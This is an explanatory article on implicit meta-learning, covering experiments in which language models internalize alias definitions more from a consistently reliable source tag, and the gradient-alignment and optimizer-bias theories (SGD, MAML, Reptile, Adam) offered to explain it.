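# Why language models learn more from reliable-seeming sources: gradient alignment and latent source inference

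## Learning more from some sources than from others

Implicit meta-learning (IML) is a change in how strongly a language model learns from later text, produced by ordinary training rather than a purpose-built algorithm. In the best-studied case, a model trains on statements from two sources, and only one source's statements fit the rest of the training data. When the model later trains on new statements from both, it learns more from that source's statements, even where nothing in the training rewards it for doing so. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in models that were small even by 2024 standards. The paper uses Wikipedia and the message board 4chan as an example. Knowing the content of a Wikipedia article probably helps to predict more of the other text than knowing the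 content of a 4chan post does.

Here, a model takes in, or internalizes, a statement if it later treats the content as true when answering related questions. Being able to repeat the statement is not enough. For example, a model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would direct a traveller looking for the tower to Rome rather than Paris.

### Training in outline

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training loss measures how badly it predicts the training text. For a document $x$ of $T$ tokens and parameters $\theta$, the loss is

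$$\ell(\theta; x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually followed.

The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla\ell$, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Moving all the parameters a short way against their slopes therefore lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this move many times, and at each step it uses a small random sample of the training documents, called a minibatch, in place of the whole collection:

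$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\nabla\ell(\theta; x).$$

Here $B$ is the minibatch and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. One pass through all the documents is an epoch. Practical optimizers rescale the steps (the main experiments here used Adafactor), but the idea is the same. The model uses the same parameters for every document, so a step that improves its prediction of one document also changes its predictions for others, which can make them better or worse.

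Pretraining is the long first round of training, on a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the resulting model on a smaller, narrower set of text. The main experiment takes place entirely during fine-tuning.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A model can use a fact from its prompt, the text it is currently processing, or from its training. Putting a fact in the prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model loses the fact once the prompt is gone. A fact learned in training must already be in the parameters when the question arrives.

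*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates the second case with the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without writing out any steps has presumably combined two facts from its training, Swift's birth year (1989) and that year's winner. If it had written "1989" first, it could have read the year from its context and would have had to recall only the winner.

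A fact in the prompt is usually ready for use in whatever way the question demands, but training on a sentence may only teach the model to produce that sentence. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, trained repeatedly on a single new statement, could learn to recite the fact without being able to use it flexibly. Lengthening the training from 24 steps to 192 did not help with questions that required the model to apply the fact, combine it with another or reason about what would follow if it were otherwise. Training on 24 differently worded examples of recall and restatement helped considerably more, and cut the accuracy gap to 5.4 percentage points. Models that fit a statement can therefore differ in how well they internalize it, and IML is a finding about what affects that difference.

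### The two-stage experiment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted a setting in which they controlled everything the model could know about a source. They used the language model Pythia-2.8B and took the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers from a database of notable people. They wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. They gave most of the dates only as a century or decade, because an exact birthday would identify a person almost as well as a name.

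They then replaced each person's name in the questions with an alias, a random string of characters. (The examples below shorten aliases to three letters, as the paper does.) A QA pair is a question and answer about a person under an alias, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". A separate kind of training document, a definition, links an alias to a name, as in "[tag] xyz Cleopatra". The tag is a random six-character string that represents the definition's source. There are two main tags, and since both are random, any difference in how the model treats them must come from the fine-tuning.

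One alias, bgn, is enough to follow the whole procedure. Its definition will say that bgn is Darwin.

In Stage 1, the model trains for 20 epochs on data about people other than bgn. For 1,000 of them, a definition with the reliable tag names the right person. For example, one definition links xyz to Cleopatra, and the answers about xyz (a queen, living in Egypt, born in the first century BC) fit Cleopatra. For another 1,000, a definition with the unreliable tag names the wrong person. For example, one links abc to Socrates, but the answers about abc describe a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century. Definitions and QA pairs are always separate documents, so the model never has a definition in context when it predicts an answer. It can use the definition of xyz only if it has stored that definition.

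At this point the experimenters can already ask the model, "What did bgn do?" In the illustration in Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, an earlier version of the paper, the model answers "King". That is a sensible guess for a string that had not appeared in its training data, because the data include many royals.

Stage 2 starts from the Stage 1 parameters and lasts 10 epochs. The model trains on new definitions, with no QA pairs. Some definitions carry the reliable tag, such as "[reliable tag] bgn Darwin", and others carry the unreliable tag, such as "[unreliable tag] qwe Curie". The experimenters then ask again what bgn did, and in the illustration the answer has changed to "Scientist". The answer for qwe is still "King", though Curie was also a scientist.

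The full division of the 4,000 people also includes some groups for comparison:

| Group | People | Definition in training | QA pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, reliable tag | 1,000 | Names the person the answers fit | Yes |
| Stage 1, unreliable tag | 1,000 | Names somebody else | Yes |
| Stage 1, no definition | 400 | None | Yes |
| Stage 1, real names kept | 400 | None | Yes |
| Stage 2, reliable tag | 320 | Yes | None |
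| Stage 2, unreliable tag | 320 | Yes | None |
| Stage 2, brand-new tag | 320 | Yes | None |
| Aliases never trained on | 240 | None | None |

Stage 2 takes only about 40 parameter updates (ten epochs over 960 definitions, in minibatches of 256 documents), compared with well over a thousand in Stage 1. So whatever makes the model treat bgn and qwe differently must be largely in place when Stage 2 begins.

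The researchers ran all of this with 20 random seeds, using new aliases, new tags and a new assignment of people to groups for each seed. The average result therefore could not be due to a quirk in one tag's spelling or to one unusually famous group.

### Two ways of measuring the gap

The first measure uses ordinary questions of the six kinds in the training data. For each person in Stage 1, the experimenters used five questions for training and held back the sixth as a test. For people in Stage 2, all six were test questions. An answer is counted as correct if it exactly matches an accepted one. In Stage 2, the accepted answers are those that fit the person in the definition, whichever tag the definition carries. For example, "scientist" is right for bgn and would have been right for qwe.

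After Stage 1, the model did best on held-out questions about people with reliable-tag definitions, worse on people with no definition, and slightly worse again on people with unreliable-tag definitions. The last drop is a little surprising, because it means the model had absorbed some of the false definitions even though they could only interfere with the training answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to simple association, since the alias and the wrong name appear side by side. The model therefore learns less from the unreliable source but does not reject it outright.

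The main result is that, after Stage 2, accuracy was higher for aliases defined with the reliable tag than for those defined with the unreliable one. The researchers plot the gap as curves but give no number for it in the text, where they describe the differences in learning as "small but significant". The effect looks much larger in their illustration, where bgn switches completely to "Scientist" and qwe doesn't change at all, than it does in the averages.

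Ordinary questions are an imprecise test because some are close to multiple choice (gender, for instance), so even aliases that the model has never seen score well above zero. The second measure, entity attribution, tests the identity directly with questions such as "What is the name of bgn?" Other wordings ask what bgn means, what it stands for and who bgn is. No question of this form appears in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy was lower overall, but the gap between the two tags was substantially larger, and it appeared with all four wordings. Part of the reason is probably that lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer has to be one name out of thousands. But "What is the name of bgn?" is also closer to the definition than "What did bgn do?", and so easier to answer once the model has stored the link, which is why the two measures are best read together.

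On entity attribution, the new tag, which first appeared in Stage 2 and so had no track record, did better than the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. When they trained on the Stage 1 and Stage 2 data together, the reliable tag did better than the new one. The two-stage result on this measure therefore supports a comparison between the two familiar tags, but not the stronger claim that a good record gives a source an advantage over one the model knows nothing about.

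### Why the result is puzzling

In Stage 1, a model would internalize reliable definitions because doing so lowers its training loss. Storing that xyz is Cleopatra helps it predict "Queen" and "Egypt", whereas storing that abc is Socrates doesn't improve its predictions.

Stage 2 offers no such benefit for either tag. Write $D$ for the set of Stage 2 definitions. The loss in that stage is

$$L_2(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\ell(\theta; d),$$

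and no question or answer appears anywhere in it. To lower it, the model has to predict strings such as "[reliable tag] bgn Darwin", and that is all. Take two settings of the parameters that give these strings the same probabilities. Suppose that under one setting the model answers "Scientist" when asked about bgn, and under the other it answers "King". Their Stage 2 losses are equal. The loss has no preference between a model that has internalized the definition and one that has merely memorized it, and it applies in exactly the same form to both tags. In his doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), Krasheninnikov describes the effect in the same terms: internalization is selective although the loss treats all statements identically.

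Training losses for the two kinds of definition are essentially identical within each stage, which is evidence against the idea that the model simply learned the reliable-tag strings better. The model predicts "Curie" after "[unreliable tag] qwe" about as well as it predicts "Darwin" after "[reliable tag] bgn". The difference appears only when a question requires the information in another form.

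Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, by analogy with MAML, a 2017 algorithm designed to find starting parameters from which a few further gradient steps will generalize well. Stage 1 seems to leave the model at such a starting point, although the optimizer was not set up to search for one. Internalizing the reliable tag's definitions more would have been the right policy if Stage 2 had included QA pairs like those in Stage 1, but it included none.

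The label "implicit meta-learning" (IML) can fairly be questioned, because any training changes how a model responds to later training, sometimes in uninteresting ways. In a July 2024 summary with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov lists as an open problem how to define IML precisely enough to distinguish it from more "mundane" forms of generalization.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers put each definition directly before its questions in the same document. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and to ignore those with the unreliable one, even for aliases it had never seen. This is ordinary use of a prompt, because the tag, the definition and the question appear together and a rule such as "use what follows this tag" is enough. In the main experiment, however, the model answers a question about bgn with no tag in the prompt, so the tag must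 have had its effect earlier, or left some trace in the parameters.

### Which models show it

Across the Pythia family, the effect first becomes noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grows with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this because the task depends on general knowledge, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the UK. If they are right, the effect grows partly because larger models have more of that knowledge. This is consistent with the weak version of the effect found in much smaller networks trained from scratch on a task that needs no such knowledge.

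The larger GPT-Neo models and Llama 2 7B also show IML. The researchers built a second dataset from questions about books, films and other creative works. This dataset was harder for the models, and only the largest GPT-Neo model showed IML on it. Pythia-2.8B showed IML on both datasets, though on ordinary questions the gap was smaller for creative works than for famous people.

The replication is doubtful for T5-3B, which, unlike the other models, uses one part of the network to encode the input and another to generate the output. The paper's main text describes it as a successful replication, but the detailed results are much less clear. With single-stage training, something like IML seemed to be present while accuracy was falling, and the researchers write that it is not clear what is going on. With two-stage training, the Stage 1 difference between tags was barely visible for famous people,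 and for creative works neither that difference nor IML seemed to appear. These results are too uncertain to support a claim about all architectures.

The two stages are not essential. When Pythia-2.8B trained for 20 epochs on all the data mixed together, the effects were just as strong. The researchers still reasonably prefer the two-stage version as evidence, because in the mixed version the model learns about the tags and about bgn at the same time, and the two kinds of learning can interact in ways that are hard to trace. But the mixed version is closer to pretraining, where text from good and bad sources arrives in no particular order.

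All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and random tags with a perfectly consistent history are very different from the cues in real documents. A later experiment suggests caution about generalizing from one to the other. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines models fine-tuned on synthetic documents that assert made-up facts, and cites IML as a reason to expect that credible-looking documents would work better. The apparent credibility of the source made no strong difference. It mattered more that the documents stated the fact directly and agreed with the invented background around it. Replacing technical language with lay language did weaken belief on some tests, but that change often made the documents more generic as well, so it is weak evidence about trust. The experiment did not attempt to replicate IML, since it had no Stage 1 in which particular cues built up a track record of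 reliability. Still, it suggests that the trust in sources a model learns from pretraining can be too weak to matter much when a set of documents asserts something clearly and consistently.

### Names and explanations

The effect was first called "out-of-context meta-learning" in Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2023), *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models*. It then became "meta-out-of-context learning", or meta-OCL. Since 2024 it has been called "implicit meta-learning", because many readers found the phrase "out-of-context learning" confusing.

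There are two main accounts of why language models learn more from some sources than from others. On the gradient-alignment account, SGD tends to find parameters at which a training step on a definition with the reliable tag also improves answers to questions about the same alias, and this property carries over to new definitions with that tag. On the latent-source account, the model infers how trustworthy each source is, which it never observes directly, and this inference determines what it learns or later recalls. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives the plainest version of the latent-source account, treating a source's reliability as a hypothesis that the model infers from how well the source's statements explain the rest of the data.

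The 2024 paper discusses three explanations. The first is gradient alignment. The second is selective retrieval, in which the model learns which stored definitions to use when it answers a question. The third is that the model learns meanings for the tags, roughly "is" and "is not". Selective retrieval and learned meanings both depend on what the model has learned about the source, so both count as versions of the latent-source account, although selective retrieval doesn't require an explicit judgement of trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that gradient alignment and selective retrieval could both be true, since gradient alignment would explain why training produces the effect and selective retrieval would explain how the parameters carry it out.

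## How gradient descent could favour useful text

The model uses the same parameters for all documents, so a Stage 2 training step on the definition "[reliable tag] bgn Darwin" also changes the probability of answering "Scientist" to a question about bgn. The gradient-alignment account requires this change to be larger for the reliable tag, and requires that something in Stage 1 made it larger.

### One step on a definition

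Write $g_D$ for the gradient of the loss on a definition $D$, and $g_Q$ for the gradient of the loss on a question and answer $Q$ about the same alias. One SGD step on $D$ alone moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_D$. If the step is small, the loss on $Q$ changes by

$$\Delta \ell_Q \approx -\eta\, g_D\cdot g_Q = -\eta\,\lVert g_D\rVert\,\lVert g_Q\rVert\cos\varphi .$$

The inner product $g_D\cdot g_Q$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The norm $\lVert g\rVert$ is a gradient's length, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine of $\varphi$ is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

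Suppose the two gradients have norms 2 and 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss on the question falls by 0.1 × 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.10 if their cosine is 0.5, and by 0.02 if it is 0.1. For a one-token answer, the first drop raises the answer's probability by about 11% of its current value and the second by about 2%. If bgn's definition has the first cosine and qwe's has the second, equal training on the two definitions teaches the model five times as much about bgn as about qwe, at least at first.

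The gradient norms matter as much as the angle between the gradients. A definition with a cosine of 0.1 and a gradient norm of 10 would also lower the loss by 0.10.

In the actual experiment, each step averages over 256 definitions, so bgn's own definition contributes only 1/256 of the step, and the other 255 also change the answer about bgn. Neither bgn nor qwe appears in training before Stage 2, so nothing distinguishes the two aliases at that point. The other definitions should therefore shift the answers about both by similar amounts on average, so any lasting difference has to come from the aliases' own definitions, each of which the model trains on ten times.

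If the gradients of reliable-tag definitions are better aligned with those of their questions, IML follows almost directly from this formula. It is much harder to explain why Stage 1 would produce this alignment.

### Two small steps and one large one

The usual explanation relies on a side effect of taking finite steps on small batches. Deriving it requires only two minibatches, A and B.

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be their gradients at the starting point $\theta_0$. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. A step on A leads to $\theta_0-\eta g_A$. At that new point, the gradient of B is no longer $g_B$ but approximately $g_B-\eta H_B g_A$. After the step on B, the parameters are therefore at

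$$\theta_{AB}=\theta_0-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2 H_B g_A+O(\eta^3).$$

In the opposite order, the last correction is $\eta^2 H_A g_B$. The average over both orders is

$$\bar\theta=\theta_0-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(H_B g_A+H_A g_B\right)+O(\eta^3).$$

By the product rule, the bracket is the gradient of the inner product $g_A\cdot g_B$, so

$$\bar\theta=\theta_0-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B)+O(\eta^3).$$

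The first two terms are what a single combined step would give, with both gradients measured at $\theta_0$. The additional last term moves the parameters towards values where the inner product of the two gradients is larger. If A contains a definition and B contains a question about it, this movement makes training on one help more with the other.

However, a larger inner product need not mean better alignment. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, currently equal to 1, and both minibatches have the loss $\theta^2/2$, so that each gradient equals $\theta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the combined step takes $\theta$ from 1 to 0.80, while two separate steps take it from 1 to 0.90 and then to 0.81. The difference of 0.01 matches the formula exactly. But the two gradients already pointed in the same direction, so they could not become better aligned. The extra term only left $\theta$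 at a value where both gradients are slightly larger.

Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, derive a version for a specific order of batches, without averaging. In the second of two steps, they find a term that increases the inner product between the current batch's gradient and the gradient already used for the previous batch. They point out that either better alignment or larger gradients would increase this product. A separate term works against larger gradients by penalizing the norm of the average gradient.

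### The modified loss

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the calculation to a whole epoch. They compare the optimizer with gradient flow, an idealized descent that follows the slope continuously instead of in steps. A real optimizer drifts from this path because it moves in a straight line during each step. *Backward error analysis* describes the drift by finding a slightly different loss whose continuous path passes close to the points the optimizer visits. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) had applied this method to full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the data.

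Let $C$ be the average loss over the training set, and divide the set into $m$ minibatches with losses $C_1,\dots,C_m$. Smith and colleagues show that after one epoch the average SGD result, over all orders of the minibatches, lies close to the path of gradient flow on

$$\tilde C(\theta)=C(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert\nabla C_k(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The second term is an implicit regularizer, meaning that nobody writes it into the training code. Among parameter settings that fit the data equally well, it favours those with small minibatch gradients. Its effect on any one step is tiny, of order $\eta^2$, but where the ordinary loss is flat, little opposes the effect and it can build up over many steps.

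The formula contains no inner product between different minibatches, which looks inconsistent with the derivation above. The difference lies in the baseline. Gradient flow over the same total distance has a second-order term of its own, and for two minibatches that term is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{4}\nabla\lVert g_A+g_B\rVert^2=\frac{\eta^2}{4}\nabla\left(\lVert g_A\rVert^2+\lVert g_B\rVert^2+2g_A\cdot g_B\right).$$

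Subtracting it from SGD's term, $\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B)$, cancels the inner products and leaves $-\frac{\eta^2}{4}\nabla(\lVert g_A\rVert^2+\lVert g_B\rVert^2)$, which penalises only the gradient norms. The one-parameter example shows the same thing. Gradient flow ends at about 0.819, two small steps at 0.810 and one large step at 0.800. The small steps end with a smaller gradient than the flow, but a larger one than the large step.

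| Baseline for the two small steps | What the small steps favour by comparison |
|---|---|
| Continuous gradient flow | Smaller $\lVert g_A\rVert^2+\lVert g_B\rVert^2$ |
| One combined step of the same total length | Larger $g_A\cdot g_B$ |
| Two full-batch steps, each with the same learning rate | Smaller $\lVert g_A-g_B\rVert^2$ |

Alignment appears only in the comparisons with large-batch steps. A large-batch step effectively penalizes the inner product between minibatch gradients as well as their norms, and small steps avoid the inner-product penalty. Describing SGD as seeking aligned gradients is therefore a little misleading.

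The last row of the table corresponds to the way Smith and colleagues split their regularizer:

$$\tilde C=C+\frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert\nabla C_k-\nabla C\rVert^2 .$$

The middle term is the penalty that full-batch descent has as well. The final term penalizes the variance of the minibatch gradients, meaning how far they scatter around their average. After averaging over the ways of dividing $N$ documents into batches of size $b$, the variance term becomes

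$$\frac{N-b}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\eta}{4b}\,\Gamma(\theta),\qquad \Gamma(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\nabla\ell_i(\theta)-\nabla C(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on document $i$. When the dataset is much larger than a batch, the strength of this term is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate halves it, and at full batch it disappears. This is why Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the batch size in their experiments.

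There is good evidence that the regularizer matters for image classifiers. Smith and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a learning rate too low to produce much implicit regularization. When they added the regularizer to the loss explicitly, test accuracy rose. The best penalty strength was $2^{-6}$, the same as the best learning rate for ordinary training, as the theory suggests.

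In another test they replaced each SGD step with 16 smaller steps on the same minibatch, which keeps the total movement per batch about the same but weakens the implicit penalty. Test accuracy at the best learning rate fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, even though the network received 16 times as many updates. Neither experiment tested whether gradients from related examples had become aligned, which the account of IML requires.

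### The same term in a meta-learning algorithm

The inner product had already appeared in work on deliberate meta-learning. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) analysed MAML and two related algorithms that need less computation. MAML takes trial steps from its starting parameters on one set of a task's examples, then measures the loss on another set. It improves the starting parameters by calculating how changing them would change that later loss.

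With a single trial step on minibatch 1 and a test on minibatch 2, the gradient with respect to the starting parameters is

$$g_{\text{MAML}}=g_2-\eta H_2g_1-\eta H_1g_2+O(\eta^2)=g_2-\eta\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)+O(\eta^2).$$

Descending along it lowers the ordinary loss and raises the inner product between the two minibatches' gradients. This fits the first-order formula, in which a large inner product means that a step on one minibatch also helps with the other.

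First-order MAML leaves out the expensive calculation of how the trial step itself depends on the starting point. Reptile, which the paper introduced, is simpler still. It takes several ordinary SGD steps on one task, moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the result, and goes on to another task. After averaging over minibatches, all three updates contain the same two ingredients in different proportions. For two minibatches they are:

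| Method | Weight on the ordinary gradient | Weight on $-\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1 | $\eta$ |
| First-order MAML | 1 | $\eta/2$ |
| Reptile | 2 | $\eta/2$ |

Reptile's row is the two-minibatch calculation above, since its inner loop is plain SGD. Its inner-product term is a quarter as strong, relative to the ordinary gradient, as MAML's. In all three methods, the term's relative weight grows with the learning rate and the number of steps, as long as the product of the two stays small. OpenAI's announcement of the algorithm, *Reptile* (2018), suggested that the finding might also help explain why ordinary SGD generalizes. The gradient-alignment account of IML is a specific version of that suggestion.

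The analogy is imperfect because the inner products in Reptile and MAML are between gradients on minibatches *from the same task*. If learning about one alias counts as a task, Reptile would take several steps on documents about xyz alone, then several on documents about abc. Stage 1 instead shuffles all the data, so each batch mixes definitions and questions about many people.

Nichol and colleagues show how much this can matter with a small example in which each task is to learn a sine wave of random height and phase. The waves average out to zero, so a network trained on all of them jointly learns to output zero, which is not a useful starting point for learning a new wave. Reptile also produces a network that outputs roughly zero, but that network can fit a new wave closely after 32 gradient steps on ten sampled points. IML may be an easier case for ordinary joint training because its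 definitions and questions share the tag across people.

In *Sequential Reptile*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pretrained multilingual models on several languages and found that the cosine similarity between different languages' gradients tended to fall during ordinary joint training. This is another reason for caution about the account of IML, because it shows that ordinary fine-tuning can make gradients less aligned despite any weak bias the optimizer has toward aligning them. To counter the fall, they drew the minibatches in Reptile's inner loop from all the languages in turn, so that the inner-product term applied across languages. On question answering in nine languages, this raised the average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) from 76.5 to 78.5.

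### From the bias to implicit meta-learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues combine these results into a two-stage hypothesis. In Stage 1, training moves the model to a region of parameter space where the gradients of reliable-tag definitions align with those of their questions, and those of unreliable-tag definitions align less. They suggest this happens because aligning the reliable-tag gradients does less harm to the training loss. In Stage 2, the model starts from that region, so updates on new reliable-tag definitions also change the model's answers to questions about them.

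The earlier examples show what their brief remark about harm could mean. A gradient step on "[reliable tag] xyz Cleopatra" can make "Queen" more likely, as the questions about xyz require. For a step on "[unreliable tag] abc Socrates" to align with the training questions about abc, it would have to make "King" more likely. The model already associates Socrates with philosophy, so it could do this only by distorting that knowledge or building a special exception, and either would probably make it less accurate elsewhere.

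The variance penalty gives a similar result without explicitly referring to sources. Suppose an internal connection carries the content of a definition into answers about its alias, and the gradient norms are again 2 and 1. The squared distance between the definition's gradient and the question's gradient is then $5-4\cos\varphi$. Suppose also that the connection gives xyz a cosine of 0.5, because the definition supports the training answers, and abc a cosine of −0.5, because a step towards "philosopher" works against "King". Without the connection, both cosines are zero.

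| | Squared distance with the connection | Squared distance without it |
|---|---|---|
| xyz, reliable tag | 3 | 5 |
| abc, unreliable tag | 7 | 5 |

The total is lowest when the model keeps the connection for definitions with the reliable tag and removes it for the others. A penalty that applies equally to every document could therefore still lead the model to treat sources differently, because the sources differ in whether their statements agree with the questions.

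Stage 2 then needs no further bias towards either tag, because the first-order formula accounts for the effect. Stage 2 may well be too short to undo an arrangement that developed over the whole of Stage 1. But bgn did not appear in Stage 1, so the model cannot reuse an alignment between xyz's definition and xyz's questions. The alignment has to depend on the tag and hold for any alias that follows it. The theory of SGD does not guarantee this kind of generalization, although the researchers did measure better-aligned gradients for new reliable-tag definitions before the model had trained on them.

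Most of this story could also hold without the implicit bias. Using reliable definitions already lowers the *ordinary* training loss in Stage 1. That alone could build the connection, which would also align the gradients. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard gradient alignment as part of the mechanism, but say it is unclear what causes it and whether SGD's bias is responsible.

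The account claims that aligned gradients cause the difference in Stage 2, and the first-order formula makes this plausible. Its separate claim that the implicit bias of SGD creates the alignment has considerably weaker support.

### Where the argument is weak

The variance penalty covers every pair of documents, and the pairs that matter for IML are a very small share of them. One can rewrite $\Gamma$ as

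$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert\nabla\ell_i-\nabla\ell_j\rVert^2 .$$

Stage 1 has 2,000 definitions and 14,000 QA pairs, which form about 128 million pairs of documents. Only 10,000 of these, or roughly one in 12,800, match a definition with a question about the same alias. The model could reduce the total just as well by making its gradients for questions about nationality more similar to one another. The matched pairs may still respond more strongly than most, since they share an alias and the content of one is relevant to the other, but the theorem does not imply this.

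Shrinking the gradients also reduces the penalty. In the earlier example, the definition and question gradients have norms of 2 and 1 and a cosine of 0.1, so their squared distance is 4.6. Raising the cosine to 0.5 reduces the distance to 3, while halving both gradients at the original angle reduces it to 1.15. Halving them makes transfer *worse*, because the inner product falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and a step on the definition now reduces the question's loss by less. Smith and colleagues' regularizer therefore rewards alignment only if the norms are held roughly fixed, a condition that Krasheninnikov and colleagues state.

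A model that fits every training example perfectly has gradients of zero, so its penalty is zero regardless of how its gradients were arranged earlier in training. The language models in these experiments always have some loss, because no model can predict which alias the next shuffled question will be about. But they can fit the answers almost perfectly, and those are the tokens that matter here.

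The theorem also requires the learning rate $\eta$ times the number of batches in an epoch, $m$, to be small enough that terms of order $(m\eta)^3$ can be ignored but terms of order $(m\eta)^2$ cannot. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. An epoch in Stage 1 has about 63 batches, and whether that is too many depends on the learning rate and on how sharply the loss curves.

Their result also describes the average over batch orders, while a real run follows only one. They note that a run can match the average by going through the batches once and then again in reverse. Ordinary training reshuffles each epoch and has no such guarantee. A result about averages is more relevant when many seeds are run, as in the IML experiments. The calculation for two successive steps avoids the requirement about a whole epoch, but it shows only that the inner-product term exists locally,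 not what it adds up to over a thousand steps.

### The experiments did not use plain SGD

The most serious mismatch is in the optimizer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their language models with Adafactor, which belongs to the same family as Adam, the most common optimizer for language models. Both divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been, so parameters with small gradients move much further than they would under SGD.

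This changes the first-order formula. If the optimizer multiplies the definition's gradient by a matrix $P$ of scaling factors, the loss on the question changes by about $-\eta\,g_Q^{\top}Pg_D$. The ordinary inner product can then wrongly predict whether the loss rises or falls. In a two-parameter example with $g_D=(3,\,0.1)$ and $g_Q=(0.2,\,-1)$, the inner product is 0.5, so an SGD step on the definition with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the question's loss by 0.05. Adam with its averaging switched off uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so it would move both parameters by the same amount. At the same learning rate, it would raise the question's loss by 0.08. Real gradients have billions of entries and need not behave like this, but ordinary cosine similarity is only a proxy for the effect of an Adafactor step.

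The implicit bias changes as well. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, carried out the backward error analysis for Adam and RMSProp, an older relative. Adam keeps a running average of gradients, with decay rate $\beta_1$, and a running average of squared gradients, with decay rate $\beta_2$. Values closer to 1 mean a longer memory. For full-batch training, the modified loss during most of training is approximately

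$$C(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}-\frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\right)\lVert\nabla C(\theta)\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. At the common settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, the coefficient is $-990\eta$. The minus sign means that Adam usually works *against* reducing the gradient norm, where SGD works towards it. Late in training the gradients can become so small that a constant in Adam's formula, there to prevent division by zero, takes over. The bias then turns back into an SGD-like penalty.

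RMSProp is the case $\beta_1=0$, for which the coefficient is $-999\eta$. This case is probably closer to Adafactor, which by default keeps an average of the squared gradients but not of the gradients themselves. The match is not exact, because Adafactor also compresses that average and changes its decay rate during training.

In *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) trace the reversal to the optimizer's memory. They approximate an optimizer that depends on its past steps with one that does not, and examine the correction needed. For gradient descent with momentum, which averages past gradients, the correction strengthens the penalty on gradient norms. For AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, memory has the opposite effect. The reversal does not occur for Lion, a more recent optimizer that uses only the signs of averaged gradients.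 Practical optimizers therefore do not all share one implicit bias.

These results leave out minibatch noise, the source of SGD's variance penalty. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) add it in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*. SGD with momentum still has a simple penalty on gradient variance divided by batch size. For Adam, the noise contributes five terms, and their combined effect depends on $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and the batch size. In small batches, the noise can offset the full-batch tendency towards larger gradients. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9, raising $\beta_2$, which averages squared gradients over more steps, strengthens the preference for flatter regions in small batches and weakens it in large ones. The theory predicts that the effect reverses at a batch size of about twice the "simple noise scale", the variance of individual gradients divided by the squared norm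 of their average. Experiments with a small Transformer and a 280-million-parameter language model showed the predicted reversal.

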